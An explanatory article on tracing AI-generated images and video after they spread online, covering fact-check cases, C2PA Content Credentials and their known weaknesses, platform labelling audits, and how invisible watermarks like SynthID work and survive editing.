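# Tracing Synthetic Media After It Has Spread Online

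## What does it mean to know where a viral image or video came from?

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that an AI system has generated or materially altered. Tracing them means working backwards from a copy found online to its provenance, which is the file's recorded or inferred origin and editing history. The aim is usually attribution, which may mean identifying the tool that generated the item, the first account to post it, or the person responsible.

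Tracing a viral image or video to its source is hard mainly because few viewers receive the original file. They see copies that platforms have compressed and other users have cropped, screenshotted or reposted under new captions. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for words such as "flood" and "war" and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that a viewer could take for authentic. Only 14 of these carried a platform's AI label, so anyone checking the other 29 would have needed other evidence.

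### Five claims about origin

A person who asks where a video came from may want to know whether it is synthetic, which tool made it, which account posted it first, who is responsible for it, or whether what it depicts is false. People often treat evidence about one of these questions as evidence about the others.

An image or video can be clearly synthetic even when the tool that made it is unknown. In October 2026, an X user posted a video of people scooping boxed iPhones out of the sea, supposedly after a missile attack on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. The fact-checking site Lead Stories examined it in *FAKE Video Shows People Fishing iPhones Out of Water After Missile Attack* (2026). One man picks up two boxes and a second later is holding more than two. Two online detectors rated the clip 100% and 95% likely to be AI-generated, but neither these scores nor the visual error identifies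 the generator.

Identifying the tool that made an image does not identify the account that first posted it. *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is about a picture of a huge crowd that users had linked to a march on 16 May. The image contained SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, so a Google AI tool had made or edited it. Full Fact could establish only one thing about the image's online history, which was that people had been sharing it since at least February.

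Finding the first account to post a file doesn't establish who is responsible for it. The account name may be a pseudonym, and the first public poster may have received the file in a private chat. One person can also make a clip and another pass it off as news. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows 'Powerful Waves' Hitting Gordon's Bay, South Africa* (2026) reports that an earlier copy of the clip on TikTok carried that platform's label for AI-generated media, while a post on Threads presented the waves as real. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes a gap between existing provenance standards and what forensic investigators need, and proposes hiding user-identifying information inside generated content. This would identify the tool's user, who may not be the person who later wrote the false caption.

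A photograph may show a real event even if a named person admits to having run it through an AI tool. Dawn's *AI enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* reports a case from March 2026 investigated by fact-checkers at the news agency AFP. A widely shared photo showed a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand, and the file contained a SynthID watermark. But a video of the same scene was already circulating, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and AFP found an earlier, blurrier copy of the photo on Telegram that verification tools rated as real. Somebody had probably used AI to sharpen a genuine picture. The watermark reading was correct, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the event never happened.

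False claims can also spread with real footage. Full Fact's *Viral clip shows Bangladesh coast not ships stuck in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) examined genuine aerial footage of anchored ships, filmed from a plane near Chittagong airport. The iPhone video combines real events with an unsupported claim. Projectiles hit two ships near the strait on 14 October 2026, and debris spilled into the water, but there was no evidence that the ships carried iPhones.

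### What a file loses as it spreads

When someone makes a short video with a commercial generator, the evidence of its origin is richest at the moment of generation. The company's servers may hold the prompt, the time and the user's account, and the file often carries marks of AI origin. When Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools in September 2026, 15 of them contained machine-readable signs of AI origin. The files from one tool, Luma, had only a visible watermark.

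When a user downloads the file, the prompt and account name normally stay in the company's records. Converting the file to another format during the download can also remove its signed metadata, as OpenAI warns users of its tools.

When someone uploads a video, the platform records the account and time of posting. But it also decodes the video and compresses it again, often at a smaller size, to save bandwidth and storage. This changes the file's bytes and slightly changes the picture. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their files to four platforms and downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read. Compression also weakens the faint statistical traces that detection software relies on. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on face-swap and similar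 videos that had been shared on Facebook and YouTube. Detectors trained only on unshared videos missed many more fakes than detectors given further training on shared ones.

The platform may add an AI label at this stage. In the upload test, the four platforms labelled 36 of 59 posts. But the label is usually attached to the post rather than stored in the file. Only TikTok consistently wrote a trace of its label into the downloaded copies.

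A screenshot creates a new file without the original's signed metadata, and it reduces a video to a single still. An invisible watermark is more likely to survive, because it is in the pixels that the screenshot copies. Cropping the screenshot then removes whatever was near the edge, such as a logo, a username or background that might have helped to identify the location. In 14 of the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues annotated, the only mark within the picture was a small Gemini sign in the bottom-right corner, which one crop would remove.

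Reposting a file re-encodes it again and gives it a new account, date and caption. The original caption and any label identifying the file as synthetic stay with the original post, so a clip disclosed as artificial on one platform can be presented as breaking news on another.

When a label is still visible, it matters who added it. Lead Stories' *FAKE Security Camera Video Shows A Large Bull Shark Near Dock* (2026) reports that Meta had labeled the video on Instagram, while the creator had added a disclaimer on TikTok and Facebook. A creator may know how the item was made, whereas a platform infers it from marks in the file or from a detection system. Creators had applied roughly 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok.

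A file can lose evidence of its origin as it spreads, even if nobody meant to hide it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective techniques for images, distinguishes routine operations such as compression and resizing from countermeasures that target a known mark. A mark that survives routine handling may still fail against someone who sets out to remove it.

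### Four kinds of evidence

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that shows who or what made the file and how it has changed. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Its signed record is called a manifest, and the public name for such metadata is Content Credentials. An intact manifest can name a tool and list later edits, which is more detail than any of the other methods gives. But Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that valid provenance data doesn't prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Re-encoding, file conversion or screen capture can also strip the manifest, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing (2026)*.

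An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in a picture or sound that a matching detector can read. Its usefulness depends on which companies take part. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reported that Google opened its SynthID checking site to everyone on 7 October 2026, and that the site reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao services. A positive result ties an item to a participating company's tools, but a negative result is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Content provenance* cautions that an item marked "not detected" by its own checker may still have come from another company's model.

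Detection classifiers are models trained to predict from an item's content alone whether it is synthetic. They don't require the toolmaker's cooperation and can run on a screenshot, so fact-checkers use them when no identifying marks remain. They output a score, sometimes with a guess at which generator made the item.

The remaining method is to look for other copies. An investigator can run a reverse image search or compare the content's fingerprint, a short code computed from it, with stored fingerprints. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file. Of the four methods, only this one directly addresses which accounts posted the content and when. It identifies the earliest copy found, but an earlier one may have been posted in a private group or since deleted.

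All these tests can produce false positives, which wrongly report an authentic or unmarked item as synthetic or marked, and false negatives, which miss a synthetic or marked item. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for the company NewsGuard, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) ran 15 authentic news photographs through five classifiers, and 10 of the 75 results were false positives. None of the false positives came from Hive or Sightengine. But Sightengine missed 10 of 15 pictures that the auditors had heavily altered with AI. Hive had earlier given a score of 96.9% to a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café, and social media users cited that score as proof that he was dead.

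### The ship and the wave

Hive and Sightengine are also the two classifiers in a case that shows how much such evidence can establish. On 5 October 2026, the X account @BroWire_ posted a video of a huge wave engulfing a large ship and wondered in the caption how people had crossed "this ocean with medieval technology". Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026) appeared three days later.

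The fact-checker, Sarah Thompson, uploaded the video to Hive, which gave an 81.1% likelihood that it was AI-generated and listed Seedance2, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, as the potential source. Sightengine gave 99%, but only for the thumbnail. A reverse image search turned up copies from months earlier. The Instagram account @innovate.oi had posted an early one on 14 March 2026, with an AI label and a caption describing the footage as AI-generated. According to the caption, the clip had gone viral, with around 8.9 million views within a day, which suggests that it was circulating before that post. Lead Stories could not identify the original creator.

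This evidence settles one of the five claims, that the video is synthetic. The scores alone would not be enough, because Hive had rated the genuine Netanyahu video higher and Sightengine's figure is based on a single frame. The Instagram label and caption add a different kind of support, since they come from an account that specialises in AI and was presenting the clip as an AI product seven months before the X post. That account may not have made the video, so the label and caption are not conclusive either, but all the evidence found suggests that the video is synthetic.

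One classifier named Seedance2, which makes it a good lead, but Lead Stories reports no manifest or watermark that would confirm it. Checking for SynthID would probably not help, since ByteDance is not among the companies that Simons lists.

The first account to post the video remains unknown. The search showed that the video existed by 14 March, so @BroWire_ was not the first to post it. That date would also rule out any claim that the video shows a storm from that autumn. There is no evidence about who was responsible for the video.

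Whether the video is false depends on what someone says about it. Because it is synthetic, it is false when presented as camera footage of a real ship. The X caption named no vessel, place or date, so there was no reported event to check, and the evidence doesn't show whether waves bury the bows of real ships. The March caption called the same video an AI simulation of an ocean storm, so it made no false claim about the video's origin.

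## How does signed metadata work, and does it survive social platforms?

Lead Stories reported no manifest for the video of the ship and the wave. If the X post had carried one, a viewer might have found the generator's name in it instead of relying on a classifier's estimate. Manifests often disappear before a file reaches viewers, partly because the C2PA standard ties each manifest to one exact file and partly because platforms discard metadata when they process uploads. C2PA published the latest version of the standard, 2.4, in April 2026.

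### What a manifest contains

A manifest begins with assertions, which are statements about the file. In an example from C2PA (2026), a C2PA-enabled camera takes a photograph and writes one assertion about itself and its GPS location, another containing a thumbnail of the picture, and another containing a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the file's bytes. AI generators also write assertions, using a field called "digitalSourceType" to declare that AI made the file. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) examined the credentials of a video the newspaper had made with Sora, OpenAI's video app. The credentials mentioned Sora and included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

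Every manifest must contain at least two assertions (C2PA, 2025). An actions assertion lists what the signer did to the file, such as creating, editing or publishing it. A hard binding contains the hash that ties the manifest to the file. The standard allows people who handle the file later to redact some other assertions, such as a location that could endanger a photographer, but not these two.

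The camera or software then creates a claim that lists the assertions with a hash of each. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that the claim has not changed since.

Let *F* be the bytes of the file that the binding covers and *H* the hash function. The binding is an assertion that contains *H*(*F*). The claim contains the hash of every assertion, *H*(*A*₁), *H*(*A*₂) and so on, and the signature covers the claim. Editing the picture changes *H*(*F*), so the file no longer matches the binding. If the editor updates the binding to match, it no longer matches the claim, and if they then correct the claim, the signature fails. They need a private key to produce a new valid signature.

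Anyone can create a key, so a validator, the software that checks manifests, also has to establish whose key it was. It uses an X.509 certificate, which links a public key to a named holder and is the same kind of file websites use for secure connections. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities validators should accept. Since version 2.0 (January 2024), the list has been for certificates belonging to hardware and software. The signature on the Post's video therefore identifies OpenAI's tool, but not the person who wrote the prompt.

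A news publisher that wants its own name in the manifest can add a separate identity assertion and sign it with a second certificate. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets metadata standards for news media and keeps a list of verified publishers, recommends this to newsrooms.

Certificates expire, so signers usually need proof of when they signed. To get it, they send a hash of the claim to a time-stamp authority, which returns a signed token with the date (Wersényi and Koech, *Content Credentials*, 2026). A validator can then confirm that the certificate was valid on that date. Without a time-stamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the standard, gives the example of an image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary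 of State, which validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

A file's history can include several manifests. When an editor opens a signed photograph in C2PA-aware software and saves a new version, the software writes a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient. An ingredient can be the previous version of the file, a component such as one clip in a longer video, or an input such as the prompt for an AI generator. The earlier manifests are kept with the new one, so a viewer can trace the file's history back through its ingredients.

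These links are weaker evidence than the newest manifest. The file doesn't usually include the original photograph, so nobody can recompute its hash. According to C2PA's explainer, the editing software checks the earlier manifest on import and records the result, and later viewers have to rely on that record. The history can also have gaps. If someone crops the photograph in software that doesn't support C2PA and then opens it in a program that does, the next signer implicitly vouches for a crop that no manifest describes.

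Publishers may also remove a file's earlier history on purpose. Because few tools can yet redact manifests properly, IPTC advises newsrooms to remove all existing C2PA metadata when they publish and attach a new manifest. This protects sources, but viewers then have to trust the publisher about everything that happened before publication.

### Why one changed byte or a screenshot breaks the link

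SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input into 256 bits. In hexadecimal, its output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. The inputs differ by one byte, but the outputs have no visible resemblance. A validator that hashes a file can therefore determine only whether the result matches. A mismatch could mean that someone replaced a face or that a website compressed the picture slightly.

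A C2PA hard binding detects changes only to the bytes it covers, although C2PA's explainer states that any alteration, however insignificant, breaks the match. The binding has to leave out the manifest, because a manifest can't contain a hash of its own bytes. Since version 2.2 of C2PA, it may also leave out a file's ordinary metadata. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out GPS data this way. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photo from this phone, and the validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the change. These exclusions are meant to protect privacy by letting people delete a location after taking a picture, but they also let anyone insert a new one.

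A screenshot carries no manifest, because the phone saves only the pixels on its display. Copying the manifest across by hand wouldn't help, because its hash was computed from the original file's bytes and wouldn't match the screenshot. A validator finds no credentials in the screenshot, so it can't distinguish it from a picture that never had any.

Platforms could avoid this loss when they compress an upload. The standard allows for copies that someone has re-encoded or scaled without changing their meaning, so a platform with C2PA-aware software could sign the compressed copy and list the uploaded file as its ingredient. But C2PA's security guidance acknowledges that the standard offers no protection against someone removing a manifest completely, and IPTC describes the metadata as "removable by design". IPTC argues that many tools remove metadata for legitimate reasons, and that forcing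 it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control over their files.

### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA's remedy is for the toolmaker or publisher to store a second copy of the manifest in an online repository before releasing an image. They also create a soft binding, which lets someone find the manifest from the picture alone. The soft binding may be an invisible watermark that contains an identifier, or a fingerprint that the publisher stores alongside the manifest. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint should change only slightly, or not at all, when the image changes slightly.

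Suppose somebody later finds a screenshot of the image. If the image had a watermark, a validator can read the identifier in the pixels and look up the manifest with that identifier in the repository. If the publisher used a fingerprint, the validator computes the screenshot's fingerprint and searches the repository for a close match. Either way, the viewer can read the manifest missing from the screenshot.

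A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than one embedded in the file. Its hash still refers to the original bytes, so it can't show whether someone who took a screenshot also altered the picture. The match is statistical, and IPTC warns of both false positives and false negatives and suggests storing a thumbnail of the original so that people can compare the two pictures. An attacker may also cause a false match deliberately. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites security research on content crafted to match another file's soft binding and so inherit that file's history.

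A validator must also find the right repository. Most watermarking systems are proprietary because a published algorithm is easier to reverse-engineer. According to IPTC, the standard currently requires validators to query every watermarking system on an approved list. To shorten this search, a publisher can add a second, open watermark that only identifies the right system. Adobe's TrustMark can do this, but hostile users can defeat it because its design is public, so it protects only against accidental loss.

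Repositories are also expensive to maintain, and a soft binding can retrieve a manifest only if a company stored it before the file spread.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If the manifest is intact and the signature is valid, a viewer knows which key signed the claim and that nobody has altered it since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* notes that the signature doesn't certify that the assertions are true. The validator also doesn't examine the picture for signs of AI. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that the technology recognises only information that someone deliberately inserted.

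A valid manifest from an AI generator supports two of the five claims about origin: that the item is synthetic and which tool made it. A camera's manifest is supposed to support the opposite conclusion, that a lens captured the scene, but a viewer who accepts it has to trust that the camera works as intended.

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. On 4 September, the company confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. The camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots in one picture, would sign an image that the camera hadn't taken.

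PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack took this further. He generated an AI picture of a pug flying a plane and encoded it in Nikon's raw file format. Using a second Z6 III that had no C2PA certificate, he grafted the data onto a raw file template. He then used the multiple exposure mode to get the result signed. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, not a photograph of a screen, and it carried a genuine Nikon certificate marking it as the camera's own work. Horshack did this without stealing a key or breaking the cryptography.

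Nikon suspended the service and told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. It warned that the credentials on existing images could no longer serve as proof of provenance, so honest photographers lost their evidence too. Cameras that already had certificates could still sign new pictures until they next connected to Nikon's cloud service, which would delete the certificates.

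Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for revocation, and PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced a check, his fake images correctly failed. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, found that Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the AI image's signature as valid months later, while another validator, Verifieddit, rejected it. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so a viewer who tried both could not have told which was right.

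The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. It permits only an online query to the certificate authority, which can reveal to the authority whose certificate somebody is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators should instead download complete lists of revoked certificates and search them locally, which would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids this. C2PA recommends that signing tools include the certificate's status in the manifest. That status shows only that the certificate was good at the time of signing, so it would not have exposed Horshack's picture, because Nikon hadn't revoked any certificates by then.

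C2PA tries to reduce the risk of such faults by assessing the products that sign. Its conformance program has two assurance levels, sometimes called security levels. *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative (an Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard), explains that a higher level means more confidence that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. The certificate authority writes the level into the certificate, where a validator can read it. A product's design determines its maximum level, but an individual device may receive a certificate with a lower one.

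These levels are part of the conformance program, not of any one version of the technical specification. C2PA described them in September 2025, before it published version 2.3, and its list of changes for that version doesn't mention them. The two are linked by timing, as C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 in February 2026 as following the program's launch in late 2025. New features in version 2.3 include support for live video and more detailed records of edits.

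An assurance level might not have protected anyone from the Nikon fault. The assessment covers a product's design and its security at the time the authority issues the certificate, so it can't account for flaws discovered later. The quality of the assessment is also in dispute. Golaszewski and colleagues, who studied an early version of the program, conclude that it certifies products without technical review. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide, companies apply by signing a legal agreement, supplying diagrams and documents, and answering questions from staff. That is closer to the critics' account than to an independent test of the product, though C2PA's white paper states that the program also allows third-party testing.

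Golaszewski and colleagues also found that someone can replace a file's time-stamp. The time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. When they replaced the one on a test image, validators displayed the new date without any warning. IPTC maintains that recent versions have fixed the early security problems, for example by requiring secure time-stamps, but this requirement doesn't prevent someone from replacing them. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions and version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Their demonstration is stronger evidence than IPTC's general assurance, so investigators shouldn't treat a C2PA date alone as proof of when a file existed.

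### What happens on social platforms

For most viral content, these weaknesses hardly matter because the manifest never reaches the viewer. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded its Sora video to eight social platforms using the default post settings. None of the platforms, including some whose owners sit on C2PA's steering committee, kept the Content Credentials in the video or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content". The test used a single file from one generator, so it can't provide a failure rate.

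In the same month, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested whether platforms labelled AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own built-in generator but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

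Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, posting more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

A platform can label an image as having credentials and still remove the manifest from the copy it displays. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" icon on images with valid credentials, and users can click it to see which tool made the picture and who owns the signing certificate. But IPTC found that the image LinkedIn displays has no C2PA metadata, so a user who saves it and posts it elsewhere passes on a file without credentials. LinkedIn's 67% therefore describes what people saw on LinkedIn, not what a fact-checker could recover from a copy on another site. The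 upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues showed the same gap between labels and surviving marks.

### Where the label gets lost

A label can be missing because the generator added no mark that the platform can use, because the platform discarded the mark, or because the platform failed to read or display it. IPTC used Indicator's March results to work out which marks each platform seemed to recognise. The table combines IPTC's findings with Indicator's rates. A dash means that IPTC gives no result for that combination.

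| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 | OpenAI files | Google files | Meta AI files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All recognised | All recognised | Not recognised |
| Pinterest | 67% | All recognised | Not recognised | Recognised |
| YouTube | About half | All recognised | – | Not recognised |
| TikTok | About a third | – | – | Not recognised |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | – | – | Some recognised |

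LinkedIn and Pinterest have the same score for different reasons. Each recognised images from two companies and missed those from the third, which would produce a rate of 67% if the three companies supplied equal shares of the uploads. On both platforms, the chance of a label therefore depended on which company's tool made the image, and was not two in three for every AI image. LinkedIn, for example, always labelled images from OpenAI's tools and never labelled images from Meta AI.

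Generators don't always add a usable mark. Indicator found no Content Credentials in Meta AI's files, even though Meta is on C2PA's steering committee. According to IPTC, Meta instead writes "AI-generated" information into an older, unsigned metadata field called Digital Source Type. Instagram and Pinterest read this field, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently don't, so Meta's mark was of no use on those three. The Post reported that a version of Sora for software developers included neither Content Credentials nor the visible watermark, so even a platform that preserved and displayed every manifest would have had none to show for those videos.

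The Post's test is the clearest evidence of platforms discarding a mark, because the newspaper confirmed that the credentials were in the file before uploading the video. The test doesn't show whether the platforms read the manifest before discarding it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform may therefore have identified an unlabeled video as synthetic without telling its users.

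Google and OpenAI both put signed manifests in their files, but they use different versions of the C2PA specification. Pinterest's software could read OpenAI's simpler manifests but missed Google's more complex ones, which explains its results with Google images. Version 2.3 of the specification lets a tool declare which version it followed, which should make such mismatches easier to diagnose. But it also allows a validator to ignore parts of a manifest it doesn't support, so two products may follow the standard and still show users different information about the same image.

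Instagram appears to read the older metadata field but not C2PA manifests. That would explain why it labelled so few images in an audit where two of the three companies relied on C2PA, but it also recognised only some of the images from Meta AI. Other factors may have contributed, since Indicator found that the device used to upload a file also affected whether it was labelled, and differences between metadata formats don't explain that.

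IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata, since each platform would then be more likely to find one it can read. This is an easy fix for missing labels on the first platform where someone posts the file. It wouldn't help with copies that people save and repost, because a platform that strips metadata would remove both kinds. For those copies, the platform would have to keep the manifest, sign a new one or support recovery through a watermark or fingerprint.

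### How many images carry a manifest

Indicator and the Post started with AI content whose origin they knew, while IPTC's Metawatch project checks images already on websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the project's 1 July 2026 run examined 6,845 images and found manifests in 15 of them, or 0.22%. Thirteen manifests were valid, and one had an expired certificate. The other had an intact signature, but the image's bytes no longer matched the hash, which typically happens when a content delivery network re-encodes a picture.

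Metawatch doesn't sample social media. Four of the 15 images came from the website of IPTC, which signs the pictures on its blog, and the other 11 came from seven news sites, including The Astana Times and The Kathmandu Post. OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, so on these sites the signatures recorded the use of AI and design software more often than they authenticated photographs.

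The share had more than doubled from 0.09% in the 19 May run, but with so few images, a handful of new ones can produce such a rise. IPTC hopes a missing manifest will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. C2PA's explainer is more cautious and answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without credentials. In the July sample, only about one image in 456 had a manifest, so a missing one gave readers on these sites almost no reason to doubt a picture.

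## How do invisible watermarks work, and what ordinary handling do they survive?

When a platform strips a file's metadata, it removes the manifest but leaves the picture largely intact, so an invisible watermark in the pixels can remain. Whether the watermark also survives compression, cropping and screenshots depends on its design and on how much damage the detector can tolerate.

### Two ways to add the signal

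One design marks an image after the generator has made it. One neural network, the encoder, changes the image slightly, and another, the detector, checks for those changes. Engineers train the two together. The encoder marks a picture, software applies a random edit such as compression or rotation, and the detector classifies the result as marked or unmarked. The detector also classifies edited pictures that the encoder never marked. Each round of training adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes, so they learn to use patterns that tend to survive the edits.

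*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's technical account of SynthID's image watermark, expresses the system's goal as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the original image, *f*(*x*) the marked version, *g* the detector and *τ* a randomly chosen edit. Training minimises the average error of *g* in labelling *τ*(*f*(*x*)) as marked and *τ*(*x*) as unmarked. It does so under the constraint *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*, where *d* measures how different the two pictures look to a person and *ε* is the largest difference the designers will accept. A larger *ε* makes the mark easier to find after an edit, but also easier to see.

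The other design builds the mark into the generator. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with a grid of random numbers and refine this noise step by step into a picture. Gaussian Shading, a method from 2024, uses a secret key to help choose the starting noise. The numbers still look random to anyone without the key, so the finished picture looks normal. To check a picture, the detector runs the generator's steps in reverse to estimate the starting noise, then tests whether that noise fits the key.

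The generator's decoder, the network that turns a diffusion model's compressed internal representation into pixels, can also add the mark. Stable Signature, a 2023 method, retrains this decoder so that every image it produces contains the same signature. The generator has no separate watermarking step that a user could switch off.

A watermark in the starting noise can leave image quality unchanged, whereas an encoder always alters the finished picture slightly. Google still chose an encoder, mainly because one detector can then work for all its current and future generators. Watermarks built into generators would need a new detector for each model or version. Detecting a mark in the starting noise also requires reversing the diffusion model, which is slow, and Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to run detection orders of magnitude more often than generators add marks.

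### Keys, payloads and thresholds

A watermark's payload is the message it carries, such as a number identifying the generator or the customer. Its key is the secret information a detector needs to recognise the mark. Handling damages the mark, and unmarked images can resemble it by chance, so designers have to set a threshold for how close a match must be.

Suppose a company hides the same 48 secret bits in every image it generates. Its detector extracts 48 bits from any picture, marked or not, and compares them with this key. It reports a mark if 40 or more match. In an unmarked picture, each bit has an even chance of matching, as in a coin toss, so about 24 will usually match. The chance of at least 40 matches is

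[C(48,40) + C(48,41) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0000017,

where C(48,*k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits match. About 1.7 unmarked images in a million would therefore pass by accident.

Now suppose that somebody compresses a marked picture and this flips 10% of its bits. About 43 bits still match on average, and the detector finds the mark about 95% of the time. If handling flips 25% of the bits, the average drops to 36 and the detector finds the mark only about 12% of the time. Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error:

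| Matches required | Unmarked images that pass | Marks found, 10% of bits flipped | Marks found, 25% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 48 | 359 per million | 99.9% | 58% |
| 40 of 48 | 1.7 per million | 95% | 12% |
| 44 of 48 | Less than 1 per billion | 47% | 0.3% |

A threshold of 36 would detect many damaged marks that a threshold of 40 misses. But if a platform checked 100 million unmarked images, it would wrongly flag about 36,000 of them at a threshold of 36, compared with about 165 at 40. Designers usually accept missing some marks to avoid these false detections, which is one reason "not detected" is weaker evidence than "detected".

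Identifying individual users takes more bits. If the company gave each of 10,000 users a different 48-bit key and the detector tried them all, about 1.6% of unmarked images would match somebody's key. A longer key would reduce this risk, but the encoder would have to fit more information into the same picture.

Gowal and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that the bits a detector extracts from unmarked images don't behave like fair coin tosses, so a threshold from the coin-toss formula could produce more false positives than expected. They recommend setting the threshold from real examples instead. Engineers run the detector on a large set of unmarked images and record the scores. For each new image, they calculate the share of unmarked images that scored at least as high, and report a watermark only if that share is tiny. To promise a rate of one false positive in a million, they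 need about a million unmarked images.

Engineers can do the same with a set of marked images. This limits both kinds of error at once, as long as the detector is allowed to decline to answer when the evidence is unclear.

### Invisibility, capacity and robustness

Designers want an invisible mark that carries a long payload and survives heavy editing, but improving one of these properties usually makes another worse. A stronger signal survives more damage but is easier to see. A longer payload leaves less signal for each bit, so it takes less editing to destroy the message.

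The trade-off is harder for a plain logo, a pencil sketch or a smooth gradient, which has much less texture in which to hide a signal than a photograph of a forest. Gowal and colleagues say that a system can leave nearly uniform images unmarked for this reason. A missing mark in such an image doesn't necessarily mean that someone removed it.

Google DeepMind measured the trade-off by comparing SynthID-O, the version of SynthID it offers to partners, with several published methods. For each method, human raters looked for visible flaws in marked and unmarked versions of 1,000 generated images. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws, and an older method called StegaStamp added the most.

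The researchers then marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of edit, including changes of colour, added noise, overlaid text, compression and rotation. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images as marked. With edits of random strength, SynthID-O found 99.98% of the marks, and the next-best system, Meta's Watermark Anything, found 90.62%. With every edit at its most severe, SynthID-O found 99.72% and Watermark Anything found 83.37%.

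A mark that survives one kind of edit may fail after another. StegaStamp found every mark after added noise but only about a quarter after spatial changes such as rotation. Noise leaves the signal in place, but rotation moves it, so a detector looking in the original position may miss it.

These results show that a watermark can survive many everyday edits without visibly spoiling the picture. But the researchers chose edits that left the image in reasonable condition, and a copy that has passed through five apps may be in worse condition. The test's false positive rate was also about 600 times the rate in the 48-bit example. A detector for the whole internet would need a stricter setting, which would miss more watermarks.

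SynthID detects a watermark and reads its payload separately, and the payload is more easily damaged. After the most severe combinations of edits, SynthID-O's detector still found 98% of the marks but read only 89% of the payload bits correctly. The payload can hold 136 bits, and if the errors were independent, the chance of reading them all correctly would be less than one in a million. Designers can store the same information several times to correct errors, but this leaves less room for the message. A heavily edited copy may therefore still show that a SynthID partner's tool made the image, while the number that would identify the customer is unreadable.

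### Video and sound

A video gives a detector many chances to find the mark, because each frame can contain it. In the 48-bit example, suppose compression flips 25% of the bits in every frame. If the detector takes a majority vote on each bit across nine frames, and the errors in different frames are independent, only about 5% of the bits will be wrong and it will almost always find the mark. Real errors are less independent, because cropping affects every frame in the same way and compression can blur the same region for several seconds. A screenshot also loses the advantage, because it contains only one frame.

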